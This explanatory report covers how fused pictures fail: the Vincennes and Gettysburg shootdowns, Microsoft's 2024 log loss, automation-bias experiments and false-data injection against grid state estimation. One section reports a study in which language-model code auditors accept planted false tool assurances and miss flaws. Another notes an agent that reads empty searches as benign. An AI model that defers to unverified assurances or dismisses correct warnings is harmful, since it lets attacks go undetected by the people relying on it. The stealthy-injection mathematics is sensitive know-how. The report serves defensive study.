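On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar and other feeds into tracks and guides the ship's missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation, could compare the crew's recollections with the system's recordings, so this case has much better evidence than the two from 2026.

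The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew had about seven minutes. The radar correctly showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a recognised air route. The ship also correctly read a civilian code from the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers radar signals with an identifying code.

A crew member nevertheless reported a military code of a kind the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the investigators, he had selected the airliner on his screen but left the range setting of his identification equipment at Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds. The equipment probably picked up a real signal from a military aircraft at the airport, which he wrongly matched to the airliner's track.

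The label "F-14" then spread through the control room. Someone called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged the call. Operators also began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacker would, although the ship's recordings show it climbing throughout. The aircraft didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain authorised the firing of two missiles.

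Fogarty's report attributes the false descent mainly to stress and to unconscious distortion of the data by people who expected an attack. A change of track number may also have contributed. Aegis had first given the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had given it 4131. When the system recognised the two tracks as one, it kept 4131. According to one later explanation, 4474 then passed to an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's altitude. This explanation is plausible but isn't needed, since the crew also misreported an aircraft whose correct altitude was available on their consoles.

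The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small display, remember it, and compare it with the next one, during a gun battle. The investigators found no fault in the data, but they recommended putting altitude on the large screens, which suggests that the design was part of the problem.

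The captain of Sides saw the same aircraft on the shared tracks and judged it no threat to his ship. He was not under fire, and he had other reasons, such as the absence of any attack radar. Still, the two crews reached opposite conclusions from much the same picture, so the picture alone cannot explain the decision to fire.

The case of USS Gettysburg has more to do with equipment. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after hours of attacks by Houthi forces in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier for incoming anti-ship missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile narrowly missed the second jet.

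The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found problems with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and with the network that shares tracks among the group's ships. Both normally help a ship tell a returning jet from a missile. When they fail, a friendly aircraft appears without a friendly label, and on an evening of missile attacks the crew can easily mistake it for an enemy.

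The investigators still judged the decision wrong on the information available to the captain, who had lost track of the situation, and they criticised the watch team for failing to help him regain it. The ship had also trained too little with the rest of the group. A crew that knows its identification equipment is unreliable can ask the carrier where its jets are, but someone has to notice the problem, think of the question and speak up within a minute or so.

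Something similar to the confusion over track numbers happens in office networks, which commonly assign a network address to one laptop for a few hours and then to another. Suppose the payroll clerk's laptop has an address until noon and a visitor's laptop has it afterwards. If an analyst opens an alert about a morning break-in that afternoon, and the SIEM looks up who has the address now instead of who had it during the event, it will attribute the break-in to the visitor's laptop, even though every log entry is accurate.

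### A feed that disappeared: Microsoft's security logs

In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of the logs that its cloud customers use to detect intruders. It told them the gap fell between 2 and 19 September. The affected services included Entra, which records who signs in to a company's accounts, and Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. Microsoft warned Sentinel customers that the gaps could affect their ability to analyse data, detect threats and generate alerts.

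The cause was a bug in the software that collects logs on Microsoft's servers. Engineers introduced it while fixing another problem in the logging service, and it could make the software stop sending logs. When that happened, the software kept collecting logs and storing them on its own machine. Once the storage filled up, new logs overwrote the oldest ones, which were permanently lost. Microsoft took several days to identify the bug and said it was unrelated to any security compromise.

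To a customer, the loss would have looked like a month with slightly less activity. The logs did not stop altogether, and a partial loss is harder to notice than a total one. If a feed's daily volume normally varies by 10% either way, losing 5% of its records will not stand out.

A small loss of records can still disable a detection rule. The break-in at the start, with six wrong passwords and then a right one, would trigger a rule that looks for at least five failures followed by a success. If each record has a 70% chance of arriving, independently of the others, the rule fires only if the successful login arrives (70%) and at least five of the six failures do too (42%). Both happen only 29% of the time, so a 30% loss of records makes the rule miss 71% of such break-ins. In practice the records probably disappeared in blocks, as one collecting program after another got stuck. The rule would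 then miss closer to 30% of break-ins, but those would leave no record of the login at all.

The loss also means that an empty search may reflect missing logs rather than an absence of suspicious activity. An analyst who searched Entra's logs that September, found no suspicious login and closed the alert was assuming that logging had worked when it might have failed. An LLM agent that takes an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong, as ReAct did in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, would make the same mistake.

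Microsoft told customers about the gap, and the press reported it in October. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of at least two companies with missing logs that had not been notified. The harm is hard to assess because the records that would reveal an intruder from those weeks are missing. A company can search other logs from the same period if it has any that don't pass through the same collecting software.

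### What the cases have in common

| Case | What people had in front of them | What it left out | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | A standard report of nuclear components | That a chatbot had identified the cargo | A closer look at the report, just before the boarding |
| Minab | A naval facility in the target database | The analyst's note from 2019 | The strike on the school |
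| Vincennes | A track that the crew called an F-14 | Altitude, on the large screens | The loss of the airliner, then the ship's recordings |
| Gettysburg | Two tracks that the crew took for missiles | Reliable identification of friendly aircraft | The loss of the jet |
| Microsoft logs | An apparently normal stream of events | An unknown number of records | Microsoft's own checks |

In all five cases, something important was missing, and the people relying on the picture had no clear sign of it where they were looking. The target database couldn't have shown a note from a system it wasn't connected to, whereas Aegis had the airliner's altitude but displayed it in an awkward place. Better screen design could have helped the crew of Vincennes, but it would not have helped at Minab without a link between the two systems.

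Most displays also use a blank to mean two different things. An empty area on a radar screen can mean that nothing is there or that the radar isn't covering it. A target entry with no warning attached can mean that there is no school or that nobody has checked since 2019. Readers need another source to tell which it is, and under pressure most will take the blank as good news or, as on Gettysburg, fit it to the threat they already expect.

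The other shared feature is that claims gained authority without new evidence. The ship report gained it from a template. On Vincennes, the claim gained it through repetition, as each person who said "F-14" gave the next a reason to believe it, though they all relied on one misdirected reading. At Minab, repeated reviews may have had this effect. This is the double counting described earlier, but it happens in people's heads and in the wording of reports, where formulas for combining variances can't catch it. The Microsoft case fits less well because nobody there repeated a false claim, unless a security team wrote "no suspicious logins" in its monthly report and so presented missing data as a finding.

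The human failures vary more. Some people accepted what a machine gave them, a tendency called automation bias, but the crew of the Vincennes erred by overriding a machine that was right. Simply telling crews to trust the system less would have made that case worse.

### How often do pictures fail?

These cases are known because they failed, so they can't show how often fused pictures go wrong. Five failures would be alarming among a thousand fused pictures but remarkably good among a hundred million. Nobody has counted the correct ship reports, the up-to-date target entries or the times a cruiser correctly held fire on a returning jet.

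The sample is skewed in other ways too. Reporters and investigators hear much more about errors that kill people or nearly start wars than about an analyst who closed the wrong ticket. Errors that somebody catches, like the false warning of American missiles that a Soviet officer dismissed in 1983, become public only if a witness talks. Errors that nobody notices, such as missing an intruder because of a gap in the logs, never become public. The true number of failures is therefore higher than the known number, by an unknown amount.

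The features the cases share are also weaker evidence than they seem. All five had hidden gaps, but so, probably, do most fused pictures on days when nothing goes wrong. Showing that hidden gaps cause errors would require comparing pictures that display their gaps with pictures that don't, under similar conditions. Hindsight is another problem, because an investigator who knows that the aircraft was an airliner will easily find the clues that pointed to one. Still, the cases show that each fault can occur and how it did, which is enough reason to test for it.

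The cases also can't show whether working without these systems would have been better. Without Aegis, the crew of Vincennes would have had less accurate data, and there would have been no recordings to show their error. Planners would still have had a target database that listed a school as a naval facility, even if they hadn't used Maven.

A SOC can estimate its error rate by having people investigate a random sample of incidents from the original logs, including incidents that the system closed. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time. At half an hour per incident, the check takes about 19 eight-hour shifts. It will still miss errors caused by data missing from the logs. A 1% error rate may also be tolerable for alerts but not for a list of 1,000 targets, where it would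 mean ten wrong buildings.

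## Why do operators accept a wrong or opaque picture?

An operator can be right to follow a picture that turns out to be wrong. Suppose an analyst alone classifies 95% of alerts correctly, and her system classifies 99% correctly. If she can't tell which of its results are wrong, she does best to follow it every time, even though one result in a hundred will be wrong. *Over-reliance* means depending on a system more than its reliability warrants, for example by following it when a glance at another screen would have revealed the error. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence.

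*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two errors people make when they rely on automation. In an *error of commission*, a person follows incorrect directions from the automation. For example, an analyst might shut down the payroll system because a summary wrongly blames a ransomware gang. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the automation didn't alert her. The analyst might never look at a compromised laptop because no tool flagged it. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen for her to doubt.

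### A simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events.

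Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid did not announce six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure for unaided students in the third row can be derived from the other figures.

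| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed every one.

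The aid still improved the total score. According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the 12 events the aid got wrong but not of all 100. On these figures, the aid would have stopped being useful once it mishandled about 20% of events, assuming people kept relying on it to the same degree. But this estimate counts every event equally, which a SOC can't safely do.

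The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. The aid didn't make the task feel easier, and the students who had it were no better with the joystick than the unaided group. Warning people that a system makes mistakes may therefore change what they believe about it without changing what they do.

Students taking part for course credit have little at stake, so professionals might behave differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar traps, and the pilots made both kinds of error. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt responsible for checking the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signs that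 had not been there. If analysts do the same, their later accounts of what evidence they checked will be unreliable.

### Why checking fades

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias and complacency (insufficient monitoring of an automated system) as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. In a typical complacency experiment, people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watches the engine gauges. They miss many of the system's failures, but catch nearly all of them when watching the gauges is their only job.

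The review found these effects in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Practice alone did not remove them. This is discouraging for SOCs, where analysts nearly always have other tasks to attend to.

Experience on the job can make the problem worse. If a system makes one error in 500 verdicts and an analyst reviews 50 a day, she will find an error about once every ten working days. All her other checks will confirm the system's verdicts. She can reasonably check less, up to a point, but she gets little evidence of where that point is, and may get none if she stops checking altogether.

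### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge affects whether people change their answers in response to advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. The advice came from either a person or an AI system, which the researchers described as either more or less thoroughly tested.

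People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could lead an analyst who used to ignore the system to rely on it too much.

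However, the researchers couldn't randomly give some people years of experience with AI. Those who had it may also have differed in age, education or confidence. To show that the knowledge itself changed behaviour, researchers would need an experiment that trained people to different levels.

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to perform this task differently from the junior military staff who would do it in practice. A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the public and had a more accurate view of AI. This suggests that military training or selection helps, and it weakens the case for using the public as a stand-in. It doesn't show how tired operators would act under fire. The study also points out that senior officers may have decided how much to rely on a system before any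 operator uses it.

### Patriot and Aegis

Something like this happened with Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system, during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, published in 2004, found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending to land. The battery also sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew saw what appeared to be a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

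The crew also had few ways to check the system's classification. Their own communications equipment was still in transit, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their reliance on the system was therefore close to justified. The over-reliance lay more in the decision to let a crew work from one system's classification with so little to compare it with. Horowitz and Kahn describe the 2003 accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

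Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's practice with the Navy's use of Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. Both systems can automate much of the work of tracking targets and guiding missiles. The Army's procedures and training favoured the system's output over human judgement, while the Navy's did the opposite. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine, training and certification, and that efforts to reduce the bias can work but won't prevent every accident, particularly under stress. They treat Aegis as a case where bias against the automation caused harm. This fits the Vincennes, whose crew overrode correct data.

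*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study, instead traces military accidents, including the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Even a more sceptical crew could not have seen the fault on the screen.

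Both explanations can be true. Broad classification rules can cause the system to label something a missile when it isn't, and operators who routinely trust the classification can then launch in response. But the two problems need different remedies, and an inquiry that concludes only that "the operator trusted the system" may leave the faulty software in place.

### What SOC analysts report

Much less evidence comes from security operations. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) argues that more automation increases the risk that analysts stop looking for evidence that might confirm or contradict the automation's output. The article reviews earlier work and doesn't measure how often this happens.

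*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them had used large language models. They rated five risks: hallucinations, bias, over-reliance, data leaks and models getting worse over time. Over-reliance ranked highest in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. Earlier studies of SOCs had found more concern about false alarms.

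A few participants admitted that they don't always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and the model's convincing style. Some thought that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One manager described how the habit grows: people use a model at home, find that it works, start using it on security tasks, and skip one review and then another until the model is making decisions that nobody formally delegated to it.

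Participants also disagreed about who benefits. Many thought language models were most useful to junior staff, but some thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors. If both are right, the junior staff who use the model most won't reliably spot its errors.

These interviews recorded analysts' perceptions, so they can't show whether analysts miss more attacks with a language model than without one. The volunteers may also have been unusually interested in the technology. They were given a list of risks that included over-reliance, and Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the listed risks seem more important, although participants had already raised many concerns unprompted. They propose having junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model. Until someone runs such experiments, the evidence for automation bias in SOCs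 will come mostly from studies of pilots and students and from analysts' own accounts.

### Scores and summaries that hide their evidence

Analysts can only check a picture if they can see what it is based on. Many systems combine evidence into a single risk score, which can hide disagreement among the feeds. For example, if the score is the average of three feeds, each rated from 0 to 100, ratings of 50, 50 and 50 produce the same score as ratings of 0, 50 and 100.

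| Alert | Login records | Laptop monitoring | Network traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Alert B is mildly suspicious in every feed. In alert A, the login records strongly suggest an intruder, but the laptop's monitoring software reports almost nothing. The intruder may have switched that software off, or the login records may be misleading. An analyst should check whether the software is still running, but both alerts score 50, so she can't tell from the score that A should be treated differently from B.

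Summaries create a similar problem by losing *data lineage*, the record of which feeds and processing steps produced a statement in the picture. Suppose an operator reads in a summary that a laptop contacted a criminal server. The evidence may be a firewall record of an internet address, plus an eight-month-old threat list entry that marked the address as "possibly" criminal. The tool that writes the summary can drop the date and the "possibly", and a second tool that summarises the summary cannot restore them. The report on the Chinese ship's cargo had lost its lineage in a similar way.

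Losing the lineage also makes checking slower. An analyst can check a claim in a minute if it links to the firewall record and the threat list, but without those links she may need twenty minutes to work out which records to search. At 50 alerts a day, checking them all would take less than an hour with the links and more than two working days without them, so she will accept most of the summaries unchecked.

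Most research tools do little to help operators understand their results. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI for SOCs published between 2017 and 2023, and found that 88% relied on approaches that don't explain their results. Those papers mostly predate the spread of language models, which can explain any verdict on request, though such explanations may or may not help.

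### Misleading confidence

A confidence figure can help an analyst decide when to check, but only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 20% of the alerts it rates as 20% likely to be attacks should be attacks.

Calibration on test data may not carry over to a SOC, where attacks are much rarer. Suppose half the events in a test are attacks, and the system correctly reports a 99% chance of an attack for a certain pattern. By Bayes' rule, the same pattern means only a 9% chance in a SOC where 1 event in 1,000 is an attack. If the screen still shows 99%, an analyst will at first trust the alert far too much, and after a few weeks of false alarms may stop believing the figure at all.

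Even with a correct probability, an analyst has to weigh the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm. Suppose missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being a real attack, the expected loss is 10p from closing it and 1 − p from escalating it. Escalating is therefore better whenever p is above 1/11, about 9%. An analyst who thinks of a 30% chance as "probably harmless" will close alerts she should escalate.

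Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated this choice on a standard set of network records. For detectors, they used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of each connection, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They then applied three escalation rules.

| Rule | Logistic regression: missed attacks | False alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | False alarms |
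|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at 50%, uncalibrated | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Escalate at 70%, uncalibrated | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Escalate at 9%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The 70% rule represents analysts who see a raw confidence figure and escalate only when it is high. With logistic regression, it increased missed attacks by 37%. With the random forest, missed attacks hardly changed and false alarms fell by a third, so the supposedly harmful rule scored slightly better than the 50% rule on the paper's own cost measure.

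The simulation involved no analysts. Its 70% threshold is an assumption about how people behave, so it can show the consequences of such behaviour but not whether a confidence display causes it. The third rule also changes both the calibration and the threshold, so the simulation can't show how much each contributed. An extra safeguard in that rule escalates uncertain alerts that fall below the threshold, but it never applies because "uncertain" is defined as 45% to 55% and the threshold is 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 40 participants but left it for future work.

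### When do explanations help?

An explanation of an AI system's answer can expose an error or make it more persuasive. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged the tone of product reviews and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

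Even experts can accept wrong advice from an AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the advice came with images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI, even though some of the images highlighted irrelevant areas.

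Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues got a different result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants solved mazes with an AI system that suggested an exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation highlighted the route, people relied less on wrong suggestions. Checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. In easy mazes, which people could solve with little effort, the explanation did not have this effect.

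These results probably conflict because the explanations differed in how much work they took to check. A person can easily see whether a highlighted route reaches the exit, but evaluating a paragraph about a legal argument may take as much work as answering the original question. The same would apply in a SOC. If an agent reports that an account has never logged in from Brazil and links to the login records, an analyst can check in seconds. If it describes the behaviour as "consistent with normal administrative activity", she has to investigate the alert herself to find out whether that is true.

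Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted reasons and sources so that they could verify a model's output. Others warned that a model's citations aren't always reliable and that its reasoning can sound convincing even when the conclusion is wrong.

### Language models also defer to tools

A language model that reads other tools' output is in much the same position as the analyst. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how such models treat false evidence. The models looked for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code, with notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Each piece had a flawed and a repaired version.

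Some of the notes were deliberately false. They were either false assurances that flawed code contained a safety check it lacked, or false alarms that repaired code lacked a check it had. Liu and Gao compared the models' verdicts after seeing these notes with their verdicts after seeing true notes about the same operations.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances. False alarms made it better at clearing repaired code. It correctly cleared 79% of that code with false alarms and 67% with true notes, apparently because, prompted by the alarm, it looked for the check and found it. In its answers, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

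Liu and Gao then repeated the comparison on seven newer models. False assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws that four of the models found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations tested. Some models were harder to mislead, mostly because they labeled nearly everything as flawed.

The main problem seems to be that the models don't check assurances, not that they can't. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They tried eight ways of getting a model to check claims during the audit. The table shows how each changed the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found when given false assurances.

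| Remedy | Change in flaws found |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, not significant |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 points, then +7 and not significant on new code |
| Remove all assurances | No effect |
| Print the line of code that a note cites | No effect |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | +5 points |
| Check each claim in a separate step and remove the rejected ones | +6 points |
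| Check each claim separately and show which ones the code contradicts | +13 points, then +12 on new code |
| Combine judging first with the separate check | +6 points |

The only remedy that still worked on new code was the separate check that displayed the rejected claims, and it doubled the number of calls to the model. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant. Removing assurances lowered the model's detection rate by 10 points when the notes were true. The rewording had looked like the best remedy on the first set of code, but it failed on the new code. A SOC that tests a dozen prompts on the same few alerts could easily choose one that only appears to work.

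The experiment covered code in isolation, and the false notes were easier to refute than some real errors would be. But SOC systems routinely pass assurances to language models, such as an inventory entry that lists a server as fully updated or a help desk note that an employee is travelling. If an LLM agent accepts these as readily as the tested models did, one outdated entry could lead it to dismiss a real attack, whereas a false warning would be more likely to make it check again.

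### Ignoring correct warnings

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought a system should err towards raising too many alarms, because a person can discard a false alarm but can't recover a missed attack. But people learn to ignore a system that keeps raising false alarms.

The American retailer Target may have been an example. In 2013, intruders stole 40 million payment card numbers from it. Riley, Elgin and colleagues reported in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014) that a new security tool had flagged the intruders' software and that a monitoring team in India had passed the warning to Target's SOC in Minneapolis. Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. Outsiders can't tell whether the team distrusted the tool, had too many other alerts or simply misjudged this one.

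Too many alarms can cause misses even if operators trust them. At five minutes each, one analyst can review 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If the system escalates 400 and she picks at random, she has a 24% chance of reviewing any particular real attack among them. Lowering the alert threshold may therefore flag additional attacks that the analyst never reviews.

AI models, like people, can dismiss warnings. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check true notes about code, it rejected 45% of those that raised a concern but only 2% of those that gave an assurance. Some of the problems raised may have been harmless, since a check missing from one piece of code can exist elsewhere in the program. But a SOC that uses a model to filter warnings should test how many correct ones the model discards.

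It also shouldn't judge reliance by how often analysts agree with the system. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 of the system's verdicts, 900 of which are right. The first accepts the 900 right verdicts and rejects the 100 wrong ones. The second accepts 800 right verdicts and all 100 wrong ones, and rejects the other 100 right ones. Both accept 90% of the verdicts, but the first analyst makes no errors and the second makes 200.

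## How can an adversary corrupt a fused picture?

An adversary can corrupt a fused picture by sending false data that agree with the rest of it. Fusion systems mostly look for bad data by comparing feeds. This works well against faults, because a broken sensor rarely matches its neighbours. But an attacker who knows which feeds the system compares can alter them together. The attacker can also overload the people who read the feeds, without altering the feeds themselves.

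### False data that agree

The best-known mathematical result on false data comes from electricity grids. A control centre estimates the state of its grid from many meters, using the model

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities (the state), z is the list of meter readings and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers that gives what each meter should read in any state. The centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and calculates the *residual*, z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual is too large, the centre assumes that at least one reading is bad.

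Suppose two power lines carry x1 and x2 megawatts and join into a third. Three equally accurate meters measure x1, x2 and x1 + x2, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true values are 10, 5 and 15.

| Readings | Best estimate of x1 and x2 | Residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 15 | 10 and 5 | 0, 0, 0 | Correct |
| 13, 5, 15 | 12 and 4 | 1, 1, −1 | The check finds a problem |
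| 13, 5, 18 | 13 and 5 | 0, 0, 0 | False, but the check finds nothing |

In the second row, an attacker has altered only the first meter. The first two readings add up to 18 MW, but the third is 15 MW. If each meter's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 MW, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.9 MW, so a gap of 3 MW is suspicious. But the centre can't tell which meter is wrong, because all three readings differ from the best estimate by the same amount.

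In the third row, the attacker has also raised the third reading by 3. The readings now agree perfectly.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works in any system of this form. The attacker chooses the error c that he wants to add to the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

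(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual the centre would have seen without the attack. In the example, c is (3, 0) and Hc is (3, 0, 3). A more sensitive alarm wouldn't help, since it would only raise more false alarms over ordinary meter errors. This check would miss the false data however large it was, although a separate check for impossible values would catch absurd ones.

According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), an attacker who controls m − n + 1 meters has enough, where m is the total number of meters and n is the number of unknowns. In the example, this is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and any two will do. An attacker who can choose which meters to control may need far fewer. For a simulated grid with 300 nodes, about 300 unknowns and 1,122 meters, the formula gives more than 800, but Liu and colleagues found that ten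 were usually enough to give one unknown a false value of the attacker's choice. So few are needed because each unknown affects only a few nearby meters.

To carry out this attack, the attacker has to know the grid's layout, which Liu and colleagues concede is generally hard to find out, and change the readings before the centre uses them. The proof also covers only a linear approximation of power flow. A review, *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), explains that an attacker who relies on this approximation is more likely to set off the alarm in a centre that uses the full nonlinear equations. To stay hidden there, the attacker would need the centre's own estimate of the grid's state, which is difficult to get. But the review also cites attack designs that need little or no knowledge of the grid's layout, so keeping the layout secret may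 not protect the grid.

The same logic applies in a SOC, although a SOC has no equivalent of H, because no equation predicts exactly what the firewall should log when a payroll clerk opens an email. In the laptop break-in, an intruder who controls the laptop can make its monitoring software report that all is well. The firewall's logs will still show the outside connection, and an analyst who compares the two will see a contradiction. An intruder who also controls those logs can remove the contradiction.

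### Which meters need protection?

Suppose the grid's operator can secure some of the meters so that nobody can alter their readings. In the example, securing one meter is not enough, because whichever one she chooses, the attacker can still change the other two consistently.

| Protected meter | False readings that still agree |
|---|---|
| First, x1 | 10, 8, 18 |
| Second, x2 | 13, 5, 18 |
| Third, x1 + x2 | 13, 2, 15 |

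If she protects any two meters, their readings determine both x1 and x2, so a false reading from the remaining meter will contradict them. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, in general, protecting a set of "basic measurements", just large enough to determine the whole state, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. The remaining meters can stay unprotected and still make the estimate more accurate.

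Large grids have so many meters that finding the best ones to protect is hard. The 2020 survey describes early studies that searched by brute force and a later method that builds the set of protected meters step by step. An operator who can't afford to secure a complete set can protect the unknowns that matter most. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives an exact condition for when a set of secured meters protects a chosen set of unknowns, and methods of searching for the cheapest set that meets it.

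In the three-meter example, which meters are protected matters as well as how many. Protecting the first meter guarantees x1, so the attacker can falsify only x2 without detection. Protecting the third guarantees the total but neither line's share of it. An operator worried about overloading one line would therefore gain little from protecting the third meter.

### How many corrupted sensors can a system survive?

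Often nobody can guarantee that a particular sensor is safe, but it may be reasonable to assume that only a few are corrupted. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, showed how to combine readings under this assumption. Each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of the n sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The system finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and reports the range between them.

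Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a ship, and at most one of them is wrong.

| Sensor | Interval |
|---|---|
| A | 970–1,030 m |
| B | 1,000–1,060 m |
| C (corrupted) | 1,050–1,110 m |

A and B share 1,000–1,030 m, while B and C share 1,050–1,060 m. The system can't determine whether A or C is wrong, so it reports 1,000–1,060 m. The attacker has made the answer less precise, but the range still includes the true distance. If C had reported 5,000–5,060 m, which overlaps neither A nor B, the system would have reported 1,000–1,030 m and identified C as faulty. Averaging the three midpoints would have put the ship at a distance of more than 2 km.

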